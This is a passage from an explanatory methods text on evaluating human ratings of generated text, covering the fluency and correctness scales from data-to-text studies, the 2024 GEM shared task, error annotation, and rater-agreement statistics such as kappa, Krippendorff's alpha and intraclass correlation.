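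Van der Lee, Verduijn and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in a larger study, *Evaluating the text quality, human likeness and tailoring component of PASS*. They had journalism and communication students write reports from the same match data that PASS receives. Sixty other students then each rated five pairs of reports, with the match data on the same page. The fluency items were the same as in 2017, but the correctness items were new: "This report does not include extraneous or incorrect information" and "This report does not omit important information".

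The students rated the human-written reports higher on clarity and fluency and the PASS reports higher on correctness. All three differences were statistically significant, but each was only about 0.3 of a point on the seven-point scale.

The phrase "extraneous or incorrect" in one correctness item combines two faults, so a rater who finds a true but irrelevant detail has to decide whether to count it. The two correctness items also cover opposite kinds of failure, so a report that omits half the statistics can get the same average score as one that names the wrong scorer.

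Correctness scores were low for both human and computer reports, and the researchers suggest this was because most reports did not include all the data on the page. PASS was designed to leave out much of that data and report little besides the result, the goals, the missed penalties and the cards. A low average could therefore mean that the reports were short rather than wrong. A correlation between the two items, or an alpha, would have shown whether ratings on them tended to diverge, but the researchers give no alpha for any PASS scale in 2017 or 2018.

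In a second study, 171 fans of the three biggest Dutch clubs rated PASS reports on semantic differentials, which are pairs of opposite words with a row of points between them. Some pairs, such as boring/engaging, measured how appealing the text was, and others, such as difficult/easy, measured clarity. Van der Lee and colleagues describe ten pairs but list twelve. Two of the clarity pairs are "unclear/clear" and "complex/clear". The word "clear" may translate a different Dutch word in each pair, in which case the English version loses a distinction that the raters saw.

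### Seven items for 2,280 texts

Van der Lee and colleagues, who collected 11,400 judgements in the study that the Wildwood example came from, documented their scales the most fully of the group. Their fluency items are "clear", "coherent", "understandable" and "well-written", which they credit to Sundar and Clerwall. Three of the four are on Clerwall's readability list. The scale omits "pleasant to read" and "boring" from that list, so it doesn't measure whether people enjoy the text.

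The scale also combines two qualities that the PASS studies had kept apart. In 2017, clarity meant how clear and understandable a report was, and fluency meant how fluent and easy to read it was. In the later study, the fluency scale has four items. Two of them are "clear" and "understandable", and a third, "well-written", is defined as fluent and easy to read.

The researchers credit the correctness items to Hoorn and van Wijngaarden's *Web Intelligence for the Assessment of Information Quality*. Hoorn and van Wijngaarden wanted to build an online tool that would score web pages automatically. It would estimate credibility from Google's page ranking, correctness by text mining and readability from more than 200 formulas. To decide what the tool should measure, they reviewed studies of websites, many of them about health, and found that these used "quality", "credibility" and "correctness"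 almost interchangeably. They proposed assigning credibility to the source, correctness to the message and readability, if it means a match with reading level, to the user.

Under correctness they listed accuracy, completeness and depth. Van der Lee and colleagues kept accuracy and completeness and used "factual" instead of depth, which makes sense for one-sentence texts. They also gave every item a definition:

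| Item | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Clear | The overall message is clear |
| Coherent | The connections are easy to follow and correct |
| Understandable | Easy to understand, with no strange or confusing wording |
| Well-written | Fluent and easy to read |
| Factual | Describes only what is in the data table |
| Accurate | Represents the data correctly, for instance names and numbers |
| Complete | Leaves out nothing important from the table |

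The 2018 item combined additions and mistakes. The definitions separate them, with "factual" covering additions and "accurate" covering mistakes. People would not guess this meaning of "factual". If a program correctly adds that Wildwood is in England, the sentence is true but not "factual", because the table doesn't mention the country. Raters saw the definitions in the instructions and could see them again by hovering over an item. A rater who forgot them and didn't hover would probably answer a different question from the one intended.

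The definitions of the fluency items overlap much more, especially those of "clear" and "understandable". "Coherent" is also a problem because a rater must decide whether the pieces of information are connected "in a correct way", which could lead a careful rater to check the table again.

The researchers drew 40 texts at random for each combination of three training methods and nineteen subject areas, 2,280 in total. To keep the checking manageable, they included only texts whose table had two to six pieces of data. Of the 193 raters, 152 were native English speakers in the United States, and 41 were native Dutch speakers in the Netherlands who rated Dutch texts using translated items. Raters saw the 60 texts in random order so that tiredness would not always affect ratings of the same texts.

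Alpha was 0.97 for fluency and 0.92 for correctness. The scales also distinguished between the training methods. The best method, which creates extra training examples by using software to attach data to ordinary texts, had mean ratings of 5.79 for fluency and 5.56 for correctness, compared with 4.73 and 4.46 without the extra examples. These differences are over three times as large as those between PASS and the student writers.

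The researchers then had seven language experts look for errors in 180 of the worst-rated texts. The experts answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the text contains information that is not in the table and whether it leaves out information that is. These two questions are almost the same as "factual" and "complete". Because the experts checked only poorly rated texts, the error counts can't show whether highly rated texts were free of such errors.

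### Why the alphas differ

The formula from the previous section converts each alpha to a mean correlation between items.

| Study | Scale | Items | Alpha | Mean item correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graefe and colleagues | Credibility | 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Graefe and colleagues | Readability | 4 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graefe and colleagues | Expertise | 4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Van der Lee and colleagues | Fluency | 4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
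| Van der Lee and colleagues | Correctness | 3 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The alphas of 0.85 and 0.97 differ much less than the correlations between items that produced them. The fluency items had a mean correlation of 0.89, so one of them alone would have a predicted reliability of 0.89, higher than that of any four-item scale in the news study. The other three fluency items raised reliability by only 0.08, to 0.97.

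Overlapping definitions are an obvious explanation for the high correlations among the fluency items, but not among the correctness items. Adding, distorting and omitting information are separate faults, and a program could easily have one without the others. Items like these work more as a checklist than as repeated measurements of one quality, and a checklist doesn't need a high alpha. If a program only ever omitted things, "complete" would vary while "factual" and "accurate" stayed near 7, so the correlations would be low even though the scale still measured correctness. A mean correlation of 0.79 therefore needs another explanation. The faults may have occurred together because a badly trained program makes all of them, or there may have been a halo effect.

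Differences in the texts are a second reason for the gap. Graefe and colleagues used four publishable articles, each with almost 500 readers. Whether a journalist or a program had written the article explained about 7% of the variance in readability scores and 1% in expertise scores. Their alphas therefore mostly measure how consistently the items separate one reader from another. Van der Lee and colleagues had 2,280 texts, many of them poor, so their alphas depend more on the differences between texts.

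A rough calculation shows how much the spread of quality can affect alpha. The published means and standard deviations imply a standard deviation of about 2 points across all fluency judgements, which on a seven-point scale means many very low and many very high marks. The variance is about 3.9, and an alpha of 0.97 implies that 3% of it, about 0.12, is error. If the texts had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 and the same error variance, alpha would have been 0.88 and the mean item correlation about 0.65, not far above the 0.59 for readability in the news study. One group of texts in the study was that uniform: restaurant descriptions from the best training method had a mean fluency of 6.26 and a standard deviation of 1.02.

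The raters' workloads also differed. Readers in the news study gave 24 ratings, twelve for each of two articles. Raters in the larger study gave 480, eight for each of 60 texts, at one cent per rating. A rater on the fiftieth text has a strong incentive to give all eight items the same rating, which raises alpha without adding information.

The published statistics rule out the explanation that alpha is high because some raters were generous on everything and others severe. The statistical model for fluency explains 23% of the variance with all its terms included and 7% without the terms for raters, datasets and subject areas, so lasting differences between raters account for at most 16%. The other 77% depends on how a particular rater reacted to a particular text. It combines real differences between texts with impressions that no other rater shared, and either would make alpha high.

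Measuring how much each cause contributes would require an experiment that changed one thing at a time. The comparison does show that 0.97 is not evidence of a better scale than 0.85.

### One word, several constructs

The same word can also belong to different constructs in different studies, as "coherent" and "accurate" do.

| Study | "Coherent" counts towards | "Accurate" counts towards |
|---|---|---|
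| Clerwall | Readability | – |
| Van der Kaa and Krahmer | – | Trustworthiness |
| Graefe and colleagues | Journalistic expertise | Credibility |
| Van der Lee and colleagues | Fluency | Correctness |

The differences over "accurate" are mostly in the labels, apart from whether raters could check the data, but the differences over "coherent" affect the results. Graefe and colleagues found that software did better than journalists on expertise and worse on readability. If they had counted "coherent" towards readability, as Clerwall did, software's weaker score would have included one of its better qualities. Factor analysis can't settle where the word belongs, because the grouping depends on which other items are on the questionnaire. Coherence looks like competence when it appears with "entertaining" and "vivid", but like part of smooth writing when it appears with "clear" and "understandable".

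A more recent study, Wasdahl's *Machine Credibility* (2024), shows how unstable the word's position can be. Wasdahl repeated Sundar's procedure with news articles written by GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. One hundred people read an article and listed adjectives for it, and Wasdahl reduced their words to 26 items. Then 261 people, about ten per item, rated three articles each on politics, finance and technology. All of them knew a machine had written the articles.

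Wasdahl ran two factor analyses on the ratings. One forced the factors to be uncorrelated and gave five factors. The largest, which Wasdahl called quality, contained fourteen items, ranging from "honest" to "timely". "Coherent" formed a factor alone, though it was also fairly strongly linked to quality. The other analysis allowed the factors to correlate and gave nine. In that analysis, "coherent" and "technical" belonged to a factor called effort but had opposite signs, so a text that took effort was rated technical and not coherent.

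The change from five factors to nine is partly Wasdahl's choice. These methods only redistribute items among the factors the researcher has decided to keep, and Wasdahl chose how many to keep separately for each method. The second solution seems closer to how people judge, because its factors for trust, substance and clarity correlate between 0.56 and 0.62, and the first method does not allow such correlations.

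"Coherent" also replaced the readers' own word, "flowing", because Wasdahl considered it a more widely understood synonym. But a text can flow from one sentence to the next without making sense as a whole, and language models are good at producing such text. "Flowing" would fit easily on a fluency scale, but "coherent" could equally describe an argument. The replacement may partly explain why the item did not fit any scale.

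Wasdahl's readers also offered words that none of the fluency scales contain, including "wordy", "long", "rote" and "boring". Some of their words, such as "weird" and "technical", may reflect what people think of AI more than the articles themselves. But wordiness and routine phrasing are real faults, and a GPT-4 article with both could still be clear, coherent, understandable and well-written enough to get a 7 on every item of the scale from van der Lee and colleagues. That scale dates from a time when programs often wrote confusing sentences. Texts from newer models will mostly score near the top of it, and the faults readers notice in them will not affect the score.

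## Whether the items measure fluency and correctness

The items that van der Lee and colleagues used have an alpha of 0.97 for fluency and 0.92 for correctness. Raters could produce these figures by judging each quality separately or by forming one opinion of each text and using it to answer all seven items. To tell which happened, a researcher has to check how the fluency items relate to the correctness items, and how both scores relate to evidence from outside the questionnaire.

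### Factor analysis

The four fluency items and three correctness items have 21 correlations among them: six within the fluency scale, three within the correctness scale, and twelve across the two scales. The two alphas depend only on the nine correlations within the scales. They imply correlations of 0.89 within the fluency scale and 0.79 within the correctness scale. If the twelve correlations across the scales are all 0.30, the two largest eigenvalues are 4.3 and 2.0, and an exploratory factor analysis will find two groups of items. If the twelve are all 0.80, the eigenvalues are 5.9 and 0.3, and the items look like one long scale. Van der Lee and colleagues report the alphas without the twelve correlations, so readers can't tell which case applies.

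In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor. Software then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed variances and covariances. Seven items have 28 variances and covariances. A model with separate factors for fluency and correctness has 15 unknowns: seven loadings, seven error variances and the correlation between the factors. Fixing that correlation at 1 gives a one-factor model. If the fit gets clearly worse, the items measure at least two things.

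The test needs more observed variances and covariances than unknowns. Three items supply six, and a one-factor model for them has six unknowns. Edwards (2011) points out in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that such a model fits perfectly, so a perfect fit for "factual", "accurate" and "complete" alone would not show that they share one factor. Four items supply ten variances and covariances for eight unknowns, so the fit can be tested. In a one-factor model, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings. The covariance of items 1 and 2 times that of items 3 and 4 must therefore equal the covariance of items 1 and 3 times that of items 2 and 4. In the earlier example with two fluency and two correctness items, these products are 12.96 and 1.44, so one factor cannot fit, even though alpha is 0.80.

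Each judgement of a text depends on both the text and the rater, so a factor found in the raw judgements might describe how raters differ. Averaging each text's ratings before the analysis makes the factors depend more on the texts, but it does not remove an impression that all the raters share.

Even a good fit does not establish what the factors measure. Kruasom (2026) warns in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that a shared method of measurement can produce the same pattern of covariances as a shared construct. Van der Lee and colleagues introduced the fluency items with "This sentence/short text is..." and the correctness items with "Based on the data table...". Two factors might therefore appear partly because raters answered consistently within each block of questions.

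### Correlations between the scales

Psychologists look for two kinds of pattern in a set of scores. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between measures of different constructs. A common check on the latter is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

ratio = mean correlation between items of different scales / √(mean correlation within scale 1 × mean correlation within scale 2).

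This ratio estimates how strongly the two constructs would correlate if the scales had no measurement error. In the four-item example, it is 0.30/√(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.33. Researchers commonly worry when it exceeds 0.85 or 0.90. For the scales from van der Lee and colleagues, the denominator is about 0.84, so fluency and correctness items could correlate at up to 0.71 before the ratio exceeded 0.85. That is a lenient standard, since two constructs that correlate at 0.85 share 72% of their variance.

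The ratio also inherits alpha's assumption that all the items of a scale reflect the construct equally strongly. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) consider this unlikely to hold in most studies and propose a modified ratio that relaxes it.

### Fluent restaurant texts with the wrong food

Discriminant evidence can also come from a program that is good at one thing and bad at another. In the study by van der Lee and colleagues, the best training method, which added examples labelled by software, raised fluency scores on all four datasets. Correctness also rose on three of them, by 0.60 to 1.64 points. On the fourth, a set of restaurant descriptions, fluency rose from 5.08 to 6.26 while correctness fell from 4.25 to 3.86.

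The researchers found a likely cause in the software that labelled the extra examples. It made many mistakes, and the program learned from them to write sentences such as "The Cricketers is a restaurant that serves Samoan food" when the table contained no such information. Samoan, Burmese and Saint Helenian food occurred regularly only in the added examples. Raters marked the program's sentences down for correctness even though they read well.

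The difference between 6.26 and 3.86 is not good evidence on its own, because raters may be stricter about facts than about style. The comparison between training methods is better evidence, since every rater read texts from all three. But only nine people rated the restaurant texts, and the fall in correctness was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the texts' fluency did not lead raters to give them extra credit for correctness.

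The error check provides an outside measure for this result. It covered 180 texts, the 15 with the lowest average scores for each combination of dataset and training method. All seven language experts checked the same 19 texts, and each checked 23 of the rest. Their agreement on the shared texts had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate, so the error counts are an imprecise standard for judging the ratings.

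| Training of the restaurant program | Fluency | Correctness | Additions, omissions and wrong references | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 5.08 | 4.25 | 22 | 13 |
| Examples with words replaced | 5.06 | 4.20 | 20 | 17 |
| Extra texts labelled by software | 6.26 | 3.86 | 27 | 0 |

The errors match the ratings closely. All 27 errors in the most fluent group concerned content, and the experts found no faulty verbs, repetitions or unfinished sentences. But the researchers exaggerated the pattern by picking the texts with the lowest averages. In a group where nearly every text is fluent, those will be the texts with low correctness scores. Checking a random sample from each group would have avoided this.

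The counts also help to explain the alpha of 0.92 for correctness. Thirteen of the 15 fluent restaurant texts contained added information and ten omitted something, so at least eight did both. A single mistake, such as saying that Wildwood serves Samoan food instead of Indian food, can add a fact that is not in the table, misstate the cuisine and leave out the real one. A careful rater would then lower the scores for "factual", "accurate" and "complete" together, even without a halo effect.

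### Is correctness one quality or a sum of parts?

Factor analysis and alpha both assume that a construct causes the answers. Psychometricians call such a construct reflective, because each item reflects it. The model is the one behind omega, which Edwards writes as

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ,

where xᵢ is the answer to an item, λᵢ the loading, ξ the construct and δᵢ the error. Fluency fits this model fairly well. A smooth text should get higher marks for both "clear" and "well-written", and dropping one of the items would make the score less reliable without changing what it measures.

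For a formative construct, the arrow runs the other way:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ.

The items are now the parts of the construct η, the γ's are their weights, and ζ stands for parts the researcher left out. A common example is overall job satisfaction as the result of satisfaction with pay, colleagues and the work itself. Someone can be happy with their colleagues and unhappy with their pay, so the items need not correlate. Dropping the question about pay would change what the score means.

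Correctness seems to be a formative construct if its items each check for a separate fault. Fixing one fault can even make another worse, since a program that outputs only high-confidence statements will omit more. A researcher who dropped the item "complete" to raise alpha would no longer detect omissions.

One could also argue for treating correctness as reflective. A program's general ability to handle data may affect all three items, and so may a rater's sense of how faithful the text is to the table. Wrong substitutions like the Samoan food lower all three at once. On this view, a low alpha would suggest that raters had misunderstood an item.

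Edwards objects to formative measurement in general. Asking people for one rating of three different things is a well-known mistake in questionnaire design, and merging the answers to three separate questions brings the ambiguity back. The items' variances also affect what the merged score means. If one program never invents anything, its correctness score depends mostly on omissions, while another program's may depend mostly on inventions. Edwards prefers to measure each dimension with several reflective items of its own.

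Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, reply to what they call the first major backlash against these indicators. They argue that some items directly affect the construct, and that such items have serious consequences for factor analysis and reliability theory. Kruasom adds a distinction that suits the correctness scale. A plain average of three ratings is a composite, a score the researcher defines by choosing the items and their weights. Equal weights treat an omitted detail as being as serious as an invented one, which would be hard to justify for a summary of a patient's drug allergies.

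Alpha, whether high or low, cannot show whether the items are reflective or formative. Edwards notes that low internal consistency may just mean that the items are bad, and formative items can correlate by coincidence. The choice between the two readings depends on what the researcher means by correctness. For comparing text generators, the formative reading seems more useful because developers need to know which fault to fix. Under that reading, the three ratings should be reported separately, and alpha is the wrong test for them.

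### Separate ratings in the 2024 GEM evaluation

The organisers of the GEM shared task, a competition in which teams build programs for the same job, did keep the ratings separate. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for English and Spanish. The programs had to put two to seven facts into words. Some facts were true, such as Barack Obama's birth year. Others were counterfactual, such as Lady Gaga being born in the same year as Obama, or entirely fictional.

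Raters on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered one seven-point item for each of four criteria: no omissions, no additions, grammaticality and fluency. They had passed a training task, and at least two of them judged each text. The English part of the evaluation has 62,756 ratings. These are the average scores of the six programs that covered all the English data:

| Program | No omissions | No additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
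|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 5.98 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.44 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 | 5.31 | 5.79 | 5.75 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.73 | 4.56 | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.09 | 5.07 |

RDFpyrealb uses only handwritten rules and no language model. Its texts came last for grammaticality and fluency but did well on omissions, so raters can credit a clumsy text for its content. The restaurant result was the reverse, but it comes from far fewer ratings.

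The evaluation also shows that a program can rate well for avoiding additions but less well for avoiding omissions. A seventh program, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, took part only in the English task based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. It had the highest score of the seven for avoiding additions, 5.62, but came fifth for avoiding omissions, with 5.33. An average of the two ratings would have hidden this difference. *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) examines the program's intermediate steps and reports that a small model that put the facts in order sometimes lost a few before GPT-4 wrote the text.

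For most programs, however, the two ratings are correlated. In Spanish, ratings of individual texts correlate at 0.89 for omissions and additions, and at 0.97 for grammaticality and fluency. Correlations between a content criterion and a language criterion are about 0.7. If each pair of criteria is treated as a two-item scale, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio is about 0.75. Raters therefore distinguished content from language but hardly distinguished fluency from grammaticality.

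Only three programs wrote Spanish texts, and one was much worse than the others on everything, which inflates all these correlations. Sedoc and colleagues also suggest that some Spanish raters may have used language models to do the rating.

Fluency and grammaticality overlap heavily in how studies define them as well as in how raters score them. Liang and Li (2021) examined 105 papers in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* and concluded that nearly half of those that rated "fluency" had actually asked raters about grammaticality or naturalness.

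### Groups that ought to differ

Another way to test a scale is to apply it to groups of texts known to differ in quality and check that the scores differ in the expected direction. Human-written texts once seemed a safe choice for the better group, and they usually finished in the top group in earlier competitions on similar data. In the GEM evaluation, however, they scored 5.41 for fluency on the factual DBpedia data, below six of the seven programs, and 5.14 for omissions, below five of the programs.

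A result like this can mean that the scale is bad or that the assumption about the groups was wrong. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the original writers followed rules that made their sentences less natural, and that raters may judge texts against the best they have seen recently. Either would make human writing an unreliable benchmark.

The counterfactual data provide another test, because a false fact, such as Lady Gaga being born in 1961, should not affect ratings of grammaticality. SaarLST's grammaticality score dropped from 6.18 on true facts to 5.95 on counterfactual ones, and DCU-NLG-PBN's from 6.06 to 5.67. Raters may have marked down the strange content, or the programs may have written worse sentences when the facts were odd. RDFpyrealb's rules build sentences in the same way whatever the facts, and its grammaticality score was 4.32 on true facts and 4.38 on counterfactual ones.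 This suggests that the drops came from the other two programs writing worse sentences, not from raters penalizing the content.

A cleaner test would deliberately damage texts. Deleting "not family friendly" from a sentence about Wildwood should lower only the "complete" rating, and swapping two words to make the sentence awkward should lower only the fluency ratings. Any other change in the ratings would show how much a flaw of one kind affects ratings of another.

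Scores near the top of the scale make all these tests harder. On the true facts in Spanish, OSU-CompLing averaged 6.70 for grammaticality. Since any rating below 7 is at most 6, at least 70% of its ratings must have been 7. The highest English average for grammaticality was 6.39, for the program that used GPT-4. When most texts get the top rating, raters cannot use the scale to distinguish good texts from better ones, and alpha and the correlations between criteria can fall just because the ratings vary little. Ratings of omissions and additions were further from the top of the scale, with no English program averaging above 6 across all the data. Content items are therefore likely to stay informative longer than fluency items for the more capable models that have appeared since.

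### Fluent wording and ratings of truth

Raters in the two studies could easily check each short text against its data. When raters can't do this, smooth wording may have more influence. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is easy to process. For example, repetition makes statements seem truer, and a native speaker can seem more truthful than one with a foreign accent. Because language models write fluently whether or not they are right, the paper warns that a halo effect can make a smooth answer look accurate and complete.

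The paper is a position paper with no new experiment on ratings of generated text, so it doesn't show how large the effect is there. The restaurant texts and RDFpyrealb's scores suggest the effect is limited when raters can check every fact. It could be much larger for a long medical answer that a rater has to judge from memory. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine of the 19 papers they examined from leading medical journals used Likert ratings to judge correctness or completeness.

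They advise splitting a text into small facts and checking each one. For the Wildwood sentence in the first section, a rater would confirm that Wildwood is a pub, serves Indian food, is in the city centre and is near Raja Indian Cuisine, and then notice that family-friendliness is missing. The sentence gets four facts out of five, and the rater has less opportunity to be swayed by how well it reads.

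### Counting errors instead of rating accuracy

Longer texts need another procedure, because a single rating can't convey much about a text with many mistakes. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, studied computer-written summaries of basketball games, which run to about 300 words and can contain dozens of mistakes. They asked people who knew basketball to highlight each error and label it as a wrong name, a wrong number, a wrong word, a misleading context, an uncheckable claim or something else.

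"Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is an example of misleading context. It follows a sentence about the Memphis Grizzlies, but Thomas scored those points for the other team. A rater who compared only the numbers would miss the problem.

Three people annotated each of 90 summaries, and a curator kept the errors that at least two had found. The final list has 1,836 errors, about 20 per summary. Four people then rechecked the errors on which the original annotators had not fully agreed. With the rest counted as valid, 98% of the errors on the list were valid.

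Each annotator found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the corrected list, and any two together found more than 95%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the list omits any errors that all three annotators missed. Even so, an error list is much more informative than an average accuracy rating of 4.2, since anyone can check each error and dispute it.

An error count depends partly on the annotator's judgment. If a summary credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and six rebounds, an annotator can mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Thomson and colleagues told annotators to choose the version with the fewest errors, but this was not always easy to find, and some sentences were so nonsensical that annotators couldn't say where the errors were. A count also gives a misspelled arena name the same weight as the wrong winner unless the researcher adds a measure of severity.

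Thomson and colleagues also define accuracy differently from van der Lee and colleagues. They count a statement as an error if it is false in the real world, but not if it is true and merely missing from the data. A program may reasonably infer that a Memphis Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis. Such inferences can make a summary more useful, but they would lower its score on the item "factual" from van der Lee and colleagues.

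They also do not count omissions. A 300-word summary of a thousand statistics must omit nearly all of them, so the useful question is whether it selected the important ones. Completeness can reasonably be part of correctness for a one-sentence restaurant description, but for a game summary it becomes a separate judgement about what readers need to know.

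## Agreement between raters

Raters A and B in the first section had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 although they differed by 3.5 points on both texts. To find out whether raters agree, a researcher has to compare their marks for the same text.

Suppose two other raters, C and D, mark six texts for "clear" on a seven-point item.

| Text | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
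| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

Raters C and D give the same mark to only one text in six. But D usually marks one point lower than C, and they put the texts in almost the same order. The coefficients of rater agreement differ mainly in how they treat that one-point gap.

### Kappa and weighted kappa

Some matches happen by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which corrects for them:

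kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed share of matches and Pe is the share expected by chance. To get Pe, imagine that C and D each shuffle their own six marks and deal them out to the texts at random. Five of the 36 possible pairings of a mark from C with a mark from D are matches, or 14%. Kappa is therefore (0.167 − 0.139)/(1 − 0.139) = 0.03, barely better than chance.

That seems harsh, because kappa treats 7 against 6 as no better than 7 against 1. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives partial credit for near misses:

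weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

With quadratic weights, the disagreement on a text is the squared difference between the two marks. The squared differences here are 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.33. Over all 36 pairings of one rater's mark with the other's, the average is 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.33/5 = 0.73. With linear weights, which use the absolute difference, kappa is 0.45.

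The same twelve marks thus give 0.03, 0.45 or 0.73, so readers of a paper that reports only "kappa" cannot tell which version it used. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends weighted kappa for ordinal items but notes that it works only for two raters. Quadratic weights also assume that the points are evenly spaced, since they count every two-point gap, anywhere on the scale, as four times as bad as a one-point gap.

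### Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal ratings

Few studies of generated text have two raters who read everything. In the study by van der Lee and colleagues, each rater read 60 of the 2,280 texts. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and any pattern of missing ratings. It has the same form as weighted kappa,

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − Do / De,

but it calculates the expected disagreement De from all pairs of ratings in the pool, whoever gave them. The observed disagreement Do uses only pairs of ratings of the same text.

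The ordinal version needs a distance between two points that doesn't depend on how they are numbered. It counts the ratings that lie between them:

distance from c to k = (number of ratings from c to k inclusive) − (ratings at c + ratings at k) / 2.

Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha can be computed by replacing each rating with its average rank among all the ratings. Raters C and D rated six texts and together gave one 2, three 3s, two 4s, two 5s, three 6s and one 7, so these ratings have the ranks 1, 3, 5.5, 7.5, 10 and 12. Text 3 got a 6 and a 4, which are 4.5 ranks apart, so their squared distance is 20.25. The squared distance between the two ratings of a text averages 6.42 over the six texts. Over all pairs of the twelve ratings, it averages 25.09, so alpha is 1 − 6.42/25.09 = 0.74.

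The distances between scale points depend on the ratings, so they vary from study to study. If nearly every rating is a 6 or a 7, those two points end up far apart, and a disagreement between them counts as a large one.

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether an agreement coefficient of 0.74 is good. Klaus Krippendorff suggested discarding data below 0.67 and drawing only tentative conclusions below 0.80, while Landis and Koch's table, which many researchers use for kappa, calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

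### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation starts by splitting the variance of the ratings. Each rating is the overall mean, plus an amount for the text, plus an amount for the rater's severity, plus a remainder. For C and D, the usual estimates are 2.2 for the variance between texts (Vt), 0.47 for the variance between raters (Vr) and 0.2 for the remainder (Ve). The main forms differ in what they count as error:

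| | One rater | Average of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Vt / (Vt + Ve) | Vt / (Vt + Ve/k) |
| Absolute agreement | Vt / (Vt + Vr + Ve) | Vt / (Vt + (Vr + Ve)/k) |

For raters C and D, consistency is 0.92 for one rater and 0.96 for the average of both. Absolute agreement is 0.77 for one rater and 0.87 for the average. Consistency ignores differences in severity, so D's extra strictness does not lower it.

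Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six forms of the intraclass correlation to one table of four judges' ratings and got values from 0.17 to 0.91. Researchers could easily make a study look good by choosing the form after seeing the results, which is why ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, recommend basing the choice on how the researcher will use the ratings.

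If the researcher compares scores with a fixed mark, for instance by publishing only texts rated 5 or higher, severity matters and absolute agreement is the right form. If every rater reads every text and only the order of the texts matters, consistency is enough. Most studies of generated text lie somewhere in between, because different raters read different texts. A text can then look better than another just because it had kinder raters. For such designs, ten Hove and colleagues count as error

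q × Vr + Ve/k,

where q is 0 if all texts have the same raters and 1/k if no two texts share any. If each batch of 60 texts in the study by van der Lee and colleagues had its own five raters, q would be about 0.195, close to the maximum of 0.2. Differences in severity would therefore affect a ranking of all 2,280 texts almost in full, though they would mostly cancel in the comparison of the three programs.

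The statistician John Bartko wrote in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate kind of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss called this restriction unwarranted and gave a counterexample. If the same judges rate everything and the researcher correlates their mean ratings with another variable, a judge's habit of marking low doesn't change the correlation.

Shrout and Fleiss also allowed researchers to treat raters as "fixed", meaning that they don't want to generalise to other raters. Ten Hove and colleagues think this is seldom if ever right for reliability. Even a court whose judges rarely change eventually replaces them, and crowd workers who rate text are easier to replace.

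### Cronbach's alpha with raters as the columns

Cronbach's alpha can also be calculated with raters instead of items as the columns of the table. With raters C and D in the columns and the six texts in the rows, the column variances are 2.8 and 2.0, and the sum of the two marks has a variance of 9.2. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 4.8/9.2) = 0.96.

Cronbach's alpha equals the consistency form of the intraclass correlation for an average of two raters, as Shrout and Fleiss state. James instead links alpha to the one-way form, which combines differences in rater severity with residual error because it assumes that each text has its own raters. For this table the one-way form gives 0.86, which differs from alpha, so Shrout and Fleiss are right.

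With items in the columns, Cronbach's alpha estimates how similar the score would be if the same rater answered four other questions of the same kind. With raters in the columns instead, it estimates how similar the order of the texts would be if another panel of the same size rated them.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, computed Cronbach's alpha over raters for an archive of 140 recorded English conversations in which learners acted out a scene about a part-time job. About 80 trained raters scored each speaker from 0 to 10 on ten criteria. For fluency, alpha was 0.979, but the reliability of a single rater was only 0.371. The Spearman-Brown formula, with raters in place of items, relates the two figures. The mean rank correlation between pairs of raters was 0.393.

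When the columns are raters, Cronbach's alpha will be high for almost any panel of 80. If one rater's reliability were only 0.10, the average of 80 would have a reliability of 0.90. Van der Lee and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.97 for fluency, nearly the same as Uehara's, but their columns were the four items, so their alpha doesn't show whether a second person would agree. A paper that reports Cronbach's alpha should therefore state what the columns were.

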